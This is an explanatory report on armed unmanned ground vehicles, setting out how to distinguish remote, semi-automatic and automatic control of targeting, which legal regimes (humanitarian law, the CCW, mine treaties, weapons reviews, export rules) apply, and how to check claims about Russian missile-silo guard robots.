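# Human control over armed unmanned ground vehicles and their legal classification

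## Armed ground robots and what it means to classify one

An armed unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), also called a ground robot, is a land vehicle that carries a weapon and has no one aboard. It may be driven by a remote operator, its own software, or both. Armies have been interested in such machines for decades, but the war in Ukraine has brought them into regular use. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that their role there in holding and retaking positions grew quickly in the six months to September 2026. By November, Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

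Makers and armies often describe these machines as working in "automatic" or "semi-automatic" mode. For example, *The Unmanned Ground Vehicles to be used in future military operations*, a survey by Andersson, mentions Russian plans from around 2020 to test a robot called Marker against targets in "automatic mode". No treaty defines the phrase. It could mean that the software aims the gun at a target an operator has picked, or that the software picks the target too. Legally, those are very different machines. Classifying an armed robot therefore means establishing which functions a person performs and which legal rules apply as a result, instead of relying on the label.

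### The parts of the machine

Wingman, a US Army prototype of the 2010s, is a useful example because three laboratories each contributed a part, and the parts are easy to tell apart. *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics* (Udvare, 2018) describes the system. The vehicle was a Humvee, the army's ordinary utility truck. Its driving system combined cameras, laser sensors for recognising objects, stereo cameras for judging terrain, computers and radios. An operator could steer it remotely or set waypoints and let the software drive between them.

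The weapon could be a standard machine gun or a fast-firing multi-barrel one, and it sat on a motorised mount, which the army calls a remote weapon system. The engineers were considering a purpose-built gun that soldiers could load and clear from a distance, which matters because no one is aboard to clear a jam. A third subsystem detected possible targets in the video, let the operator choose one, and then tracked it. It was partly meant to compensate for the delay in the wireless link, because a moving target will have shifted by the time an operator's command reaches the gun.

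The U.S. Army's *Remote lethality* mentions copper cable and optical fibre as alternatives to a radio link. In each case, the designers have to decide what the robot does when the signal stops. The humanitarian organisation Geneva Call addressed its *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026) to Ukraine's forces. For systems that can attack without further human intervention, it recommends an automatic switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base or shutting down.

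The operator's station is at the other end of the link. For Wingman, it was a second Humvee carrying five soldiers: a driver, a commander, an operator for the robot's weapon, an operator for the robot's driving, and a gunner in the hatch who could also spot targets and send their coordinates to the robot. "Unmanned" therefore refers only to the vehicle, since operating this one took more people than many crewed vehicles carry.

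### What armed robots do

Guarding is the most static of the jobs. Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, reports that a single Ukrainian robot, the Droid TW 12.7, held a key position against Russian attacks for 45 days under remote operation. Patrolling adds movement along a route. The Israeli Guardium, one of the older machines in Andersson's survey, could follow programmed patrols along a border and react within parameters its users had set. The two jobs also differ in who the robot is likely to encounter, since a robot at a front-line trench will mostly face enemy soldiers, while one on a border in quiet times may well meet a farmer or a migrant.

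In an attack, the robot advances on the enemy. Noone describes an attack on a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya and occupied a few small buildings. Operators killed the squad with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. Such attacks can also fail, as when Russian drones defeated the 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent at Russian lines without soldiers in the operation Axe covers. Russia's Uran-9 is a much heavier attack robot, with a 30 mm automatic gun and anti-tank missiles, though by Russian accounts it performed poorly in Syria.

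A robot may also carry explosives to a target, in which case the vehicle is itself the munition. Iran designed its small, cheap Heidar-1 to drive under a tank and explode where the armour is thinnest. Ukrainian troops converted a much larger vehicle, an old Soviet-designed BTR armoured personnel carrier, into a remote-controlled bomb and drove it into Russian lines, as Mukhina (2026) recounts in *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb*.

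One vehicle can move between these jobs, or out of combat altogether. The Ukrainian robot Frodo first made the news for carrying a wounded soldier. It later fired at targets up to 1.3 km away in a demonstration for border guards, according to *Ukraine's hobbit-named robot fired on targets up to 1.3 km away* (Vivdych, 2026). This change matters legally because, under Geneva Call's guidelines, forces that use an unmanned system for a humanitarian task such as evacuation must make it clearly identifiable and keep it out of military use, or it loses its protected status. Classification should therefore apply to a specific combination of vehicle, weapon, software and job rather than to a model name.

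### Driving, detecting and firing

Engineers can automate driving, detection and firing separately, and usually have. Wingman could drive itself between waypoints and pick out possible targets in a video feed, but a soldier still had to fire the weapon. A vehicle that patrols all night on its own may still need a human to fire.

The reverse arrangement is also possible and easier to overlook. An operator might drive a robot by hand to a crossroads, park it, and switch on software that fires at anyone who approaches. Under the law on weapons, this robot is more troubling than one that drives itself but leaves firing to a person, though it seems less advanced to an onlooker because it cannot navigate on its own.

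Specialists on autonomous weapons concentrate on what they call the critical functions. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, list these as identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Geneva Call adds detection. Neither list includes driving, and self-driving alone does not make a vehicle an autonomous weapon. Driving can still affect whether an attack is lawful, because where a robot goes determines whom it meets.

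A single adjective for the whole machine is therefore of little use. Even if driving, detecting and firing could each be only fully manual or fully automatic, there would be eight combinations, and real systems have intermediate settings for each. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that no formal taxonomy of levels of control exists for these weapons.

Most of the robots in Andersson's survey were remotely controlled. The most advanced could navigate and recognise targets by themselves, but Andersson did not think they could be fully relied on in battle. That judgement is some six years old and should not be applied to the machines of 2026, though the distinction between the functions is less dated.

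### Five legal questions

No single legal register lists the class of an armed robot, so classification depends on general rules from several bodies of law, each with its own test. Geneva Call observes that existing treaties and customary rules do not explicitly address the particular features of unmanned systems, including how to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and manufacturers.

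International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols and customary law. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take all feasible precautions.

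The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Løvold (2026) counts five in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The treaty's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

Those states discuss autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which they set up in 2016 after three rounds of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a consensus report. Paragraph 25 of the report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), in short, as a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

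With those names in hand, the questions a lawyer would put about an armed ground robot are these:

| Question | Where it comes from | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a LAWS? | The CCW and its expert group | Whether the rules now under discussion would cover it |
| Is this use of it lawful? | IHL in armed conflict; human rights law, especially in peacetime | Whether the operators may fire, and who answers for it if they should not have |
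| Is it a mine? | The landmine treaties | Whether restrictions on mines apply, including a complete ban for states that have accepted one |
| Must the state review it? | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and national rules | Whether the army must have its legality examined before using it |
| Must its transfer be reported or licensed? | Arms-control agreements and export law | Whether the seller needs permission, and whether governments must declare the sale |

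The first question gets most of the public attention, but its answer currently has the fewest consequences, because finding that a robot is a LAWS does not make it illegal today. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair of the expert group presents the report as a set of elements for a future instrument "without prejudging its nature". The conference met in November 2026 and gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

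Operators and commanders of any kind of armed robot can already face criminal prosecution for using it unlawfully. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that states agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, though they disagree about how. It applies equally to a robot whose operator makes every decision. Whether a use is lawful depends on the particular attack and can change within the hour. Firing a robot's gun at an enemy patrol at a crossroads may be lawful, but firing the same gun there in the same mode may become unlawful once a bus stops beside the patrol.

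A vehicle with a machine gun can resemble a mine because its victim may set it off, with no one deciding at that moment to attack that person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats anti-personnel landmines as a specific case within its discussion of autonomous weapons. Whether this resemblance brings a robot under the mine treaties depends on the treaties' exact wording.

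The duty to review applies earlier than the others, before anyone uses the weapon. It applies whether or not the robot is classified as a LAWS, because Article 36 covers new weapons in general. For autonomous systems, Geneva Call also recommends technical certification and a check that the emergency stop works. Transfer rules, by contrast, often depend on physical features such as armour and calibre, so two robots with identical bodies but quite different software may fall into the same category.

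A robot can therefore belong to one of these classes and not another. An exporter may need a licence for a machine that no one would call autonomous, and a LAWS may pass its legal review but still be wrong to use in a particular situation.

### An invented patrol robot

The test case is a hypothetical patrol robot, described in detail so that each legal test can be applied to specific facts. The robot weighs 900 kg, has light armour and carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, which is a heavy weapon for a vehicle of that size. Its sensors detect people at 400 m. A switch determines whether the robot fires only when an operator approves or fires by itself. Classifying the robot begins with what these two switch positions mean.

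Considering each function separately shows how much the specification leaves out. The machine detects people in both switch positions, but the figures do not cover whether it can establish that a person detected at 400 m is a soldier. Firing depends on the switch. The word "patrol" describes the robot's job but does not specify whether software or a remote operator drives it.

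## How to define remote, semi-automatic and automatic control

A control mode is a division of work between an operator and a machine. "Automatic" and "semi-automatic" can describe a control mode, but people also use them for guns and driving, so it helps to separate the meanings before comparing the scales that engineers and lawyers use.

### Three senses of "automatic"

Applied to a gun, "automatic" describes how it fires. An automatic gun keeps firing while the trigger is held down, and a semi-automatic gun fires one round per trigger pull. Neither term describes who or what works the trigger. The machine gun on the invented patrol robot is automatic in this sense in both positions of its switch. Software that chose people and shot them with a semi-automatic rifle would still be exercising automatic control.

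The words can also describe driving, where their meanings are imprecise even among specialists. *Defining Vehicle Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group, says experts avoid "semi-autonomous" because it could mean either a car with adaptive cruise control, whose driver must watch the road throughout, or a car that drives itself in certain conditions.

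The third sense concerns how the machine engages targets, and only this sense is directly relevant to the definitions of autonomous weapons. All three senses can appear in one article. Andersson's survey, for example, describes the Russian Uran-9's 30 mm "automatic gun", which also switches automatically between two kinds of ammunition. It reports that Marker demonstrated "automatic routing" in towns and over rough terrain before the planned tests of its "automatic mode" against targets. A hurried reader could easily mistake an automatic gun or automatic routing for evidence that a vehicle engages targets automatically.

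Russian military usage adds a further difficulty because "automatic" can apply to robots in general. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, collects several definitions. A 1983 Soviet military dictionary defined a robot as an "automatic system (machine)" with sensors and moving parts, able to take over some or all of a human operator's functions. In 1991 a Colonel Korabelnikov wrote that a military robot has an "automatic control device", but he allowed for missions with "man's direct involvement" as well as missions that follow a "wired-in instruction". By these definitions, a robot can be automatic even if a person makes every decision to fire. Russian analysts cited by Thomas wrote in 2019 that only a human using remote control was trusted with that decision. The word "automatic" in a translated Russian brochure is therefore weak evidence that software selects the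 targets.

### The scales and what they measure

Engineers have tried to replace adjectives like "semi-automatic" with numbered levels. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, not weapons. The scale's ten levels describe how a human and a computer might share a single decision.

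At level 1 the human makes the decision unaided. From levels 2 to 4 the computer's contribution grows from listing the options to suggesting one, but the human can ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to act at all.

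For a weapon, the most important step on this scale is from 5 to 6, where the operator's approval stops being necessary. The step from 8 to 9 is also one level, but it only affects the information the operator receives after the shot. The scale ranks the levels, and there is no reason to think the steps between them are equal. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously readers had taken the levels.

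A single decision is also a narrow measure, because a machine performs several tasks before it acts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In an armed robot, detecting a person belongs to the first stage, identifying that person as a soldier to the second, selecting the person as a target to the third, and aiming and firing to the fourth.

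The phrase "fires automatically" is ambiguous because it can refer to the third stage or the fourth. On any remotely operated gun, motors turn the mount and a mechanism works the trigger, so the fourth stage is heavily automated even when a person made the choice in the third. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. A soldier who approves targets on a screen has a different job from a gunner, even if both can be said to decide when to shoot.

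The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored a broader attempt called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. A working group of government agencies and contractors began it in 2003, at first to serve a US Army modernisation programme with a large family of planned robots. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, which sets out the vocabulary, distinguishes four modes of operation:

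- In remote control, the operator steers continuously while watching the vehicle directly.
- In teleoperation, the operator relies on sensor feedback such as video, and either controls the vehicle's moving parts directly or gives it one small goal after another.
- In semi-autonomous operation, the machine works by itself between human interactions.
- In fully autonomous operation, it completes an assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention and while adapting to conditions.

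These definitions cover the mission as a whole, which limits their use for weapons. A robot counts as semi-autonomous whether it drives itself between shots fired by an operator or fires by itself between stretches of driving by an operator. The definitions also use "remote control" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, since a robot steered by video from a distant bunker would count as teleoperated. This report uses the broader sense for armed robots, so remote control includes teleoperation. The vocabulary remains current in SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2019), an active recommended practice of that engineering standards body.

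*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) scores a machine on three axes. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and the amount of planning required. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and interference with communications. Human independence includes the share of the mission an operator spends interacting with the machine, the share of the plan that people prepared beforehand, and the operator's workload.

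They use a washing machine to explain why three axes are needed. It runs a whole cycle without anyone's help, but no engineer would call it highly autonomous, because its task and surroundings are so simple. This reasoning works for comparing technical capability, but it can mislead a lawyer. Like the washing machine, a crude gun that fires at any warm object in front of it has a simple task and little understanding of its surroundings, yet no person chooses whom it shoots.

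Level numbers from different scales are also easy to mix up, because "a level 5 robot" could be one that a human controls completely or one that needs no human. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 5 means that the computer acts if the human approves. The same NIST vocabulary contains a separate five-level scale of the operator's authority, on which level 1 means receiving images relayed from the vehicle and level 5 means full control of it from start to finish. In the car industry, a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere.

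A simpler vocabulary, without numbers, describes the human as in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop has to act before the weapon fires. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. These terms are useful, but people seldom specify which loop they mean. An operator may be in the loop for driving and out of it for firing. Andersson recommends keeping a human in the loop, "especially" for the decision to fire, a qualification that makes sense only because there are other loops.

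### The critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, looks at whether a person or the machine performs the critical functions, rather than using a scale of levels. It defines these functions as selecting a target and applying force to it. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports that government experts had broadly agreed that human control had to remain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". Those adjectives are no easier to measure than "automatic", which is a good reason to begin with functions.

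In a March position paper, the ICRC (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that choose and attack targets on their own after a person has switched them on. Inputs from the environment trigger a strike when they match a target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes a target profile as a generalised approximation of a type of target. For a ground robot, the profile might be a warm, human-sized shape moving at walking pace.

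This approach is useful for classifying ground robots because it disregards driving and the gun's rate of fire, and treats crude and sophisticated machines alike if both select their own targets. The ICRC also observes that any weapon system could have autonomy in these functions, so a vehicle's shape is a poor guide to its classification. ALFUS is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how well a robot copes with mud or a jammed radio.

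### Why one overall number misleads

Suppose two vehicles guard the same stretch of road through a ten-hour night. The first drives itself, and its operator spends a total of one hour looking at alarms and approving or refusing shots. The second vehicle's operator spends an hour steering it between positions, but software selects targets and fires the gun. In both cases a person interacts with the machine for 10% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' summary table, a share between 6% and 35% corresponds to human independence of 7 to 9 out of 10. Both vehicles therefore score alike on this measure, although only the first needs a person's approval to fire.

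ALFUS has other measures of human independence, and some of them might distinguish the two vehicles. But the score for each axis is a weighted average, so a difference on one measure can cancel out a difference on another. The other two axes are unlikely to help much in distinguishing the vehicles, since the road and the guard duty are the same.

Adding the axes together makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues give the example of one machine that scores 5 for mission, 5 for environment and 5 for human independence, and another that scores 2, 5 and 8. Both total 15, but in their summary table a 5 for human independence corresponds to a human approving decisions, while an 8 corresponds to a human setting broad goals and the machine keeping them informed. The total therefore doesn't show whether the machine waits for approval. Huang and colleagues thought a single index was probably over-simplified,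 and left open whether the sum meant anything useful.

Real systems can also automate some functions much more than others. Thomas describes Unicum, a Russian control system that can run ten robots at once. It assigns them roles, sends them to favourable positions and searches for targets, while an operator is responsible for attacking the targets found. Unicum would presumably get a high overall score, which would obscure the operator's responsibility for the attack.

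An article in eVTOL News, an aviation outlet, goes further and rejects intermediate levels. It argues that a person or system performs each task either autonomously or under supervision. Assessing each task separately is sound, and ALFUS levels can also be applied that way. The strict either-or division is less convincing, because "supervision" could mean that the machine must wait for permission or that someone may interrupt it, and those arrangements are very different for a gun.

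### Approving, vetoing and pre-setting

An operator can influence a shot in three ways, which descriptions of armed robots tend not to distinguish. Approving means accepting a particular target before the weapon fires at it. Vetoing means stopping an attack that will otherwise go ahead. Pre-setting means fixing limits in advance, such as an area, a period or a type of target, within which the machine selects targets and fires. US military policy makes a similar distinction between "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons.

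The easiest way to tell these kinds of control apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator has turned away to answer a radio call when a person walks into view. A robot that needs approval to fire does not shoot, but one whose operator has only a veto does. With pre-setting alone, it makes no difference whether the operator is watching, because the operator's role ended when the settings were entered.

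One robot can combine all three forms of control. It might search only inside a zone the operator has drawn, wait for approval of each target, and still let the operator veto the shot at the last second. The approval then determines the mode, because the robot cannot fire without it. A veto is a weaker form of control, and its value depends on whether the operator has enough time and information to use it.

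The table below applies these distinctions to seven functions. Its columns are modes of engaging targets, so the navigation entry is the same in each.

| Function | Remote control | Semi-automatic control | Supervised automatic control | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Operator or machine | Operator or machine | Operator or machine | Operator or machine |
| Detect | Operator, usually by video | Machine | Machine | Machine |
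| Identify | Operator | Machine may suggest; operator judges | Machine; operator may object | Machine |
| Select | Operator | Machine proposes; operator approves | Machine, unless the operator objects | Machine, within any pre-set limits |
| Aim | Operator, perhaps with aids | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Operator | Machine, only after approval | Machine, unless the operator stops it in time | Machine |
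| Stop | Operator stops firing | Operator withholds or withdraws approval | Operator must act before the shot | Operator can at most shut the machine down |

Few machines will match the same column in every row. A remotely controlled gun may have software that highlights people in the video, so the operator and the software share the detection task. When the rows indicate different modes, those for selecting and firing should determine the mode, since they show whether a person has decided to attack this particular target.

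The invented patrol robot has a switch with two positions, which can be filled in the same way:

| Function | Switch on "operator approves" | Switch on "fires by itself" |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Not specified | Not specified |
| Detect | Machine, people at up to 400 m | Machine, people at up to 400 m |
| Identify | Operator, if the image is good enough | Machine, or nobody |
| Select | Operator, by approving | Machine |
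| Aim | Not specified, probably machine | Machine |
| Fire | Machine, after approval | Machine |
| Stop | Operator refuses; withdrawal of approval not specified | Not specified |

With the switch in the first position, the robot is under semi-automatic control as long as each approval covers one target. If one press of the button allowed the gun to fire for the next ten minutes, the operator would be pre-setting a period of fire, regardless of how the switch was labelled.

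The second position is supervised automatic control if the operator receives a warning before each shot and has a working way to stop it. Otherwise it is automatic control. The description does not include enough detail to tell which applies. The entry "machine, or nobody" includes "nobody" because a robot that fires at everyone it detects skips identification altogether. The operator may not be able to tell whether a function has been automated or left out.

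### Zones and target types chosen in advance

Pre-setting is the hardest case because the operator has made a real decision, sometimes a careful one. An operator who allows fire only inside a box drawn on a map has ruled out most possible mistakes. But the ICRC's test concerns the specific target and the precise time and place, and the box leaves all three open to some degree.

How open a permission to fire is depends on the settings. If the patrol robot stands still and can see in every direction, its 400 m detection range covers about half a square kilometre. Permission to fire at any person in that area until morning is a decision about a category of people, most of whom the operator has never seen. If the operator instead permits fire only during the next minute, at the one armoured vehicle visible behind a particular wall, they have a specific target in mind and hardly anything else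 could satisfy the limits.

A workable test is therefore whether the operator had a particular target in view, and whether the robot could instead fire on something else that met the conditions. If the operator picked a particular truck and the robot can keep track of it, a human has selected the target, even if the robot fires a little later. If the robot loses the truck and then looks for anything resembling a truck, the machine has taken over the selection. This change may take only a few seconds and can happen without anyone moving the switch.

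An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may never see what it hits, but someone has chosen the place and time of the attack. If a robot instead waits to fire until a matching shape appears, at least the time of the attack depends on when someone happens to walk past.

### Automatic aiming after a human choice

Aiming aids are common and do not by themselves make a weapon automatic. Andersson describes the rifle-armed version of Iran's Heidar-1 as a remotely controlled vehicle with simple software that helps recognise targets and aim. If the operator picks the person and the software only corrects the aim, the human has still selected the target.

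The same is true when the person who picks the target is somewhere else. The NIST vocabulary includes "point and shoot", in which a soldier or vehicle designates a target for another vehicle to attack. If a soldier designates the target, that soldier's choice goes in the row for selection, even though the robot that fires may be hundreds of metres away. If another robot designates the target by itself, no person has chosen it, even if an operator is driving the second robot.

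Problems arise when the software tracks the target unreliably. If two people cross in front of the camera, for example, the tracking box may move from one to the other, leaving the gun pointed at the second person when the operator approved an attack on the first. A robot designed for semi-automatic control should treat the approval as expired whenever the software loses the target or can no longer track it reliably. Otherwise, the approval could carry over to whatever the software tracks next, and the robot could attack someone the operator never approved as a target.

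The exact moment of firing matters less. After the operator gives the command, software may wait a fraction of a second until the gun is steady. The software is then timing a shot that a human has decided on, as long as the wait is short and the scene has not changed. If the robot can hold the command for several minutes, a civilian may have moved next to the target in the meantime.

### When the link drops

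A lost connection forces the operator to do nothing, so its effect depends on the kind of control. A robot that needs approval to fire cannot get new approval and should hold its fire. A robot subject only to a veto can continue, but the operator can no longer veto its actions, so supervised automatic control has become automatic control. A robot running on settings alone may carry on as before, but no one can change those settings.

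Designs differ in what a vehicle does when it loses contact with its operator. In the NIST vocabulary, a machine that can no longer continue its original mission may stop and wait for instructions, or carry on in a degraded condition if the mission requires it. Either could be reasonable for a supply vehicle, but on an armed vehicle the choice determines whether a human still controls the gun. A robot that switches to firing by itself when it loses contact is under semi-automatic control only while the radio works, so an enemy could change its mode by jamming the signal.

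NIST defines an emergency stop as an operator's command that immediately cuts power to all moving functions and overrides every other control. The machine then stays off until the operator resets it. An emergency stop is not enough on its own, because it works only if the command reaches the robot. It is safer to let the gun fire only while it is receiving a signal from the operator's station, so that losing the signal disables it.

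Even that arrangement needs a rule for attacks already under way. If the link fails half a second after the operator approves a target, the robot could finish the attack or abandon it. Finishing it may still count as semi-automatic control if the robot fires immediately and the target is unmistakably the same. Any further target would need a new approval, which the robot could no longer receive. The description of the patrol robot covers none of this, and the position of the switch does not show what the gun would do after the link fails.

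## Checking what guard and combat robots were said to do

Most public information about armed ground robots comes from makers and defence ministries, and journalists often translate and shorten it before it reaches readers. This can change the meaning of a word like "automatic". Checking whether a robot has an automatic mode therefore means tracing the claim to its origin, then looking for evidence of the mode beyond promotional material. Russia's missile-silo guard robots are a useful test of the method because reports have described them in conflicting terms for more than a decade.

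### A procedure for testing a claimed mode

The first step is to identify which robot a report describes. Armies often develop related vehicles together, and one press release may cover several. Names are unreliable, so matching weights, weapons and ranges are better evidence that two reports concern the same robot.

The next step is to identify which function the claim describes as automatic. A claim supports automatic control only if it covers both selecting a target and firing at it. "Tracks targets automatically" covers only tracking. A phrase with no verb, such as "automatic combat system", doesn't identify the function, so any of the three senses of "automatic" could apply.

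The reliability of a claim also depends on who makes it and how they would know. Manufacturers know the design but have a product to sell, and a ministry may want to impress an adversary. Operators and test institutes are better sources on what a robot did, especially when their findings embarrass their own side. Articles based on the same press release count as one claim.

It is best to check the earliest statement in its original language where possible, or to compare several translations if the original is unavailable. An odd word in one translation may be a mistake, but odd words in the same place in two translations often reveal the original wording.

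The last step is to establish how far the mode has progressed. The evidence has to be about the mode itself, because the vehicle may be much further along.

| Stage reached by the mode | Evidence that counts | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | A brochure or official statement that names the function | An adjective with no function attached |
| Exhibited | A witnessed demonstration in which nobody operates the gun | A vehicle on a stand, or a video of it firing |
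| Tested | Trial results for that mode, with conditions and failures | An announcement that the vehicle passed its tests |
| Fielded | Orders or manuals that allow a unit to switch the mode on | Photographs of the vehicle at a base |
| Used in combat | Logs, or dated and located footage with testimony about who fired | Footage of the robot firing in a battle |

An army could use a robot in combat for years without switching on its advertised automatic mode. Video seldom shows which mode was in use, because a gun fired by software looks the same as one fired by a remote operator. When the evidence doesn't confirm the advertised mode, it makes sense to record the mode the evidence does support and list the advertised one separately as unconfirmed. The robot may still have an automatic mode, and a software update could add one later.

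The invented patrol robot is at the "advertised" stage. Its specification includes a switch that is supposed to let it fire by itself, but nobody has shown that the switch works. Evaluators could test this by moving a person-shaped target through the 400 m detection zone while the operator does nothing, once with the switch in each position. If the gun fired with the switch set to "operator approves", that label would be wrong.

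### The mobile silo guard

Russia's Strategic Missile Forces operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In March 2014 their spokesman, Major Dmitry Andreyev, announced that tests of mobile guard robots had begun and promised to deploy them at five launch sites that year, according to Sputnik's *Russian Military to Deploy Security Bots at Missile Bases* (2014).

The conflicting descriptions appear together in The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (August 2014). The newspaper called the robot an "automatic weapons system" when paraphrasing what Andreyev had told the Interfax news agency, but quoted "remote-controlled firing system" as his own term. The robot weighed 900 kg, carried a 12.7 mm machine gun and could reach 45 km/h.

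The quoted phrase is better evidence than the paraphrase. It is also more specific, because it applies remote control to firing, whereas "automatic weapons system" does not identify a function. Andreyev also announced that the military would start training robot operators in 2015, which is consistent with remote control. Another report from that spring, Army Recognition's *Russian army to use unmanned ground robot Taifun-M* (2014), describes operation over a secure wireless link, with autonomous artificial intelligence only planned for use "in the future".

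The word "automatic" may have come from the surrounding security network, whose sensors and alarms can be automated even if a person fires every gun connected to it. Andreyev had presented the robots as part of an upgrade to the "automated security systems" at the launch sites. The commander of the missile forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, later spoke of testing an "automated security system armed with an auto-cannon", as quoted in Sputnik's *Flawless Guard* (2016).

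By August 2014, the target date for the promised deployment had slipped to 2020. The following January, the missile forces were still preparing trials of both mobile and stationary systems in the Astrakhan region, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Battle Robots Near Testing for Military Use* (2015). In October 2016, Evgeny Shchelkanov, an officer of the missile forces, announced that they had finished testing one robot that year. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Rocket Troops Get Heavily Armed Robot*, he compares it to a small tractor that "knows how to detect targets". The quoted phrase covers detection but not whether a person or the robot fires.

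A stronger claim had appeared in March 2016, when TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that a mobile robot for guarding missile sites could eliminate targets "in the automatic and semi-automatic mode". TASS got this from the defence ministry's press service shortly before an exercise with the Irkutsk missile unit. The ministry said the exercise was meant to evaluate how well the robot's weapon module could track and monitor drones, so even a successful exercise would not have shown that the robot could choose people and shoot them.

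These reports may also describe different robots. The 2014 machine had a single heavy machine gun, whereas Karakayev mentioned an automatic cannon and Shchelkanov described machine guns with an automatic grenade launcher. The March 2016 claim therefore may not apply to the 2014 robot.

### The stationary sentry and its "automatic mode"

The stationary guard is a gun turret that rises from a concrete shaft. It passed military tests in 2016 with the Kozelsk missile formation, south of Moscow. Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016) describes it as remotely controlled by an operator, ready for action in under 30 seconds, and able to "fire bullets and grenades in both automatic and semi-automatic mode" at up to 400 m.

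Taken alone, the sentence most naturally describes the guns, since it is about firing bullets and grenades, and the article has just said that an operator controls the turret. But the phrase may have been attached to the wrong machine. Sputnik's *Russian MoD Releases Video of Guard Robot Test With Grenade Launcher* (2016) covers both the turret and a mobile robot with a heavy machine gun, and it quotes the ministry's statement about "automatic and semi-automatic modes" when describing the mobile robot. The quotation then mentions electro-optical and radar reconnaissance equipment, which Army Recognition attributes to the turret in the sentence just before the one about firing modes.

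Other reports support this explanation. DefenseMirror's *Russia Tests New Guarding Robot* quotes the ministry on the turret's 400 m range and circular field of fire, but the quotation does not mention an automatic mode. TASS had also used the phrase for a mobile robot eight months earlier. The most likely explanation is that someone combined descriptions of two machines, though the ministry could have used the same wording for both.

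The phrase seems to have an older source. The Diplomat's *Russia to Test New Mobile Robot at Upcoming Strategic Missile Force Drill* (2016) suggests that the mobile robot was probably a variant of the existing Platform-M. It quotes the Progress institute in Izhevsk as saying that Platform-M "can destroy targets in automatic or semiautomatic control systems". The same passage puzzlingly says that the robot can "carry out supportive tasks", where Sputnik's translation says it can "accompany" targets.

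Both oddities probably come from the Russian word *soprovozhdenie*, which ordinarily means accompanying someone but in gunnery means tracking a target. The original therefore probably described a robot that could aim its weapons, track targets and hit them in automatic and semi-automatic control modes.

If so, the phrase concerns control, not the gun's rate of fire, at least for the mobile machine. But it covers aiming, tracking and hitting together, without specifying which the machine can do unaided. It could describe a robot that chooses whom to shoot, or one that keeps its gun on a person an operator has picked. So even the reconstructed Russian wording doesn't establish automatic control in the sense used here.

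The evidence for remote control of the turret is better. The War Zone's *Russia’s Unmanned Missile Silo Sentry Is Right out of the Game “Contra”* concludes that a person with a joystick presses the trigger. According to the designer, Dmitry Perminov, the radar can detect a person about 7 km away. The camera then turns towards the target, and someone can identify it before deciding whether to engage. At 5 km/h, a person would need well over an hour to walk from the edge of radar coverage into range of the guns, so an operator would often have time to look. In the one real incident Perminov described, which happened during testing and involved no shooting, the robot filmed a man sawing through an electric cable, and a team went out and caught him.

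### Guns at the silos in 2026

Satellite images from June 2018 provide separate evidence that Russia installed gun turrets at its silos. Kristensen, a specialist in nuclear forces, analysed the images and identified new turrets at a launch control centre and two silos near Kozelsk, some still under construction. The formation based there had tested the 2016 sentry. But the images do not establish that the turrets were the same model, and they cannot show who controls the guns.

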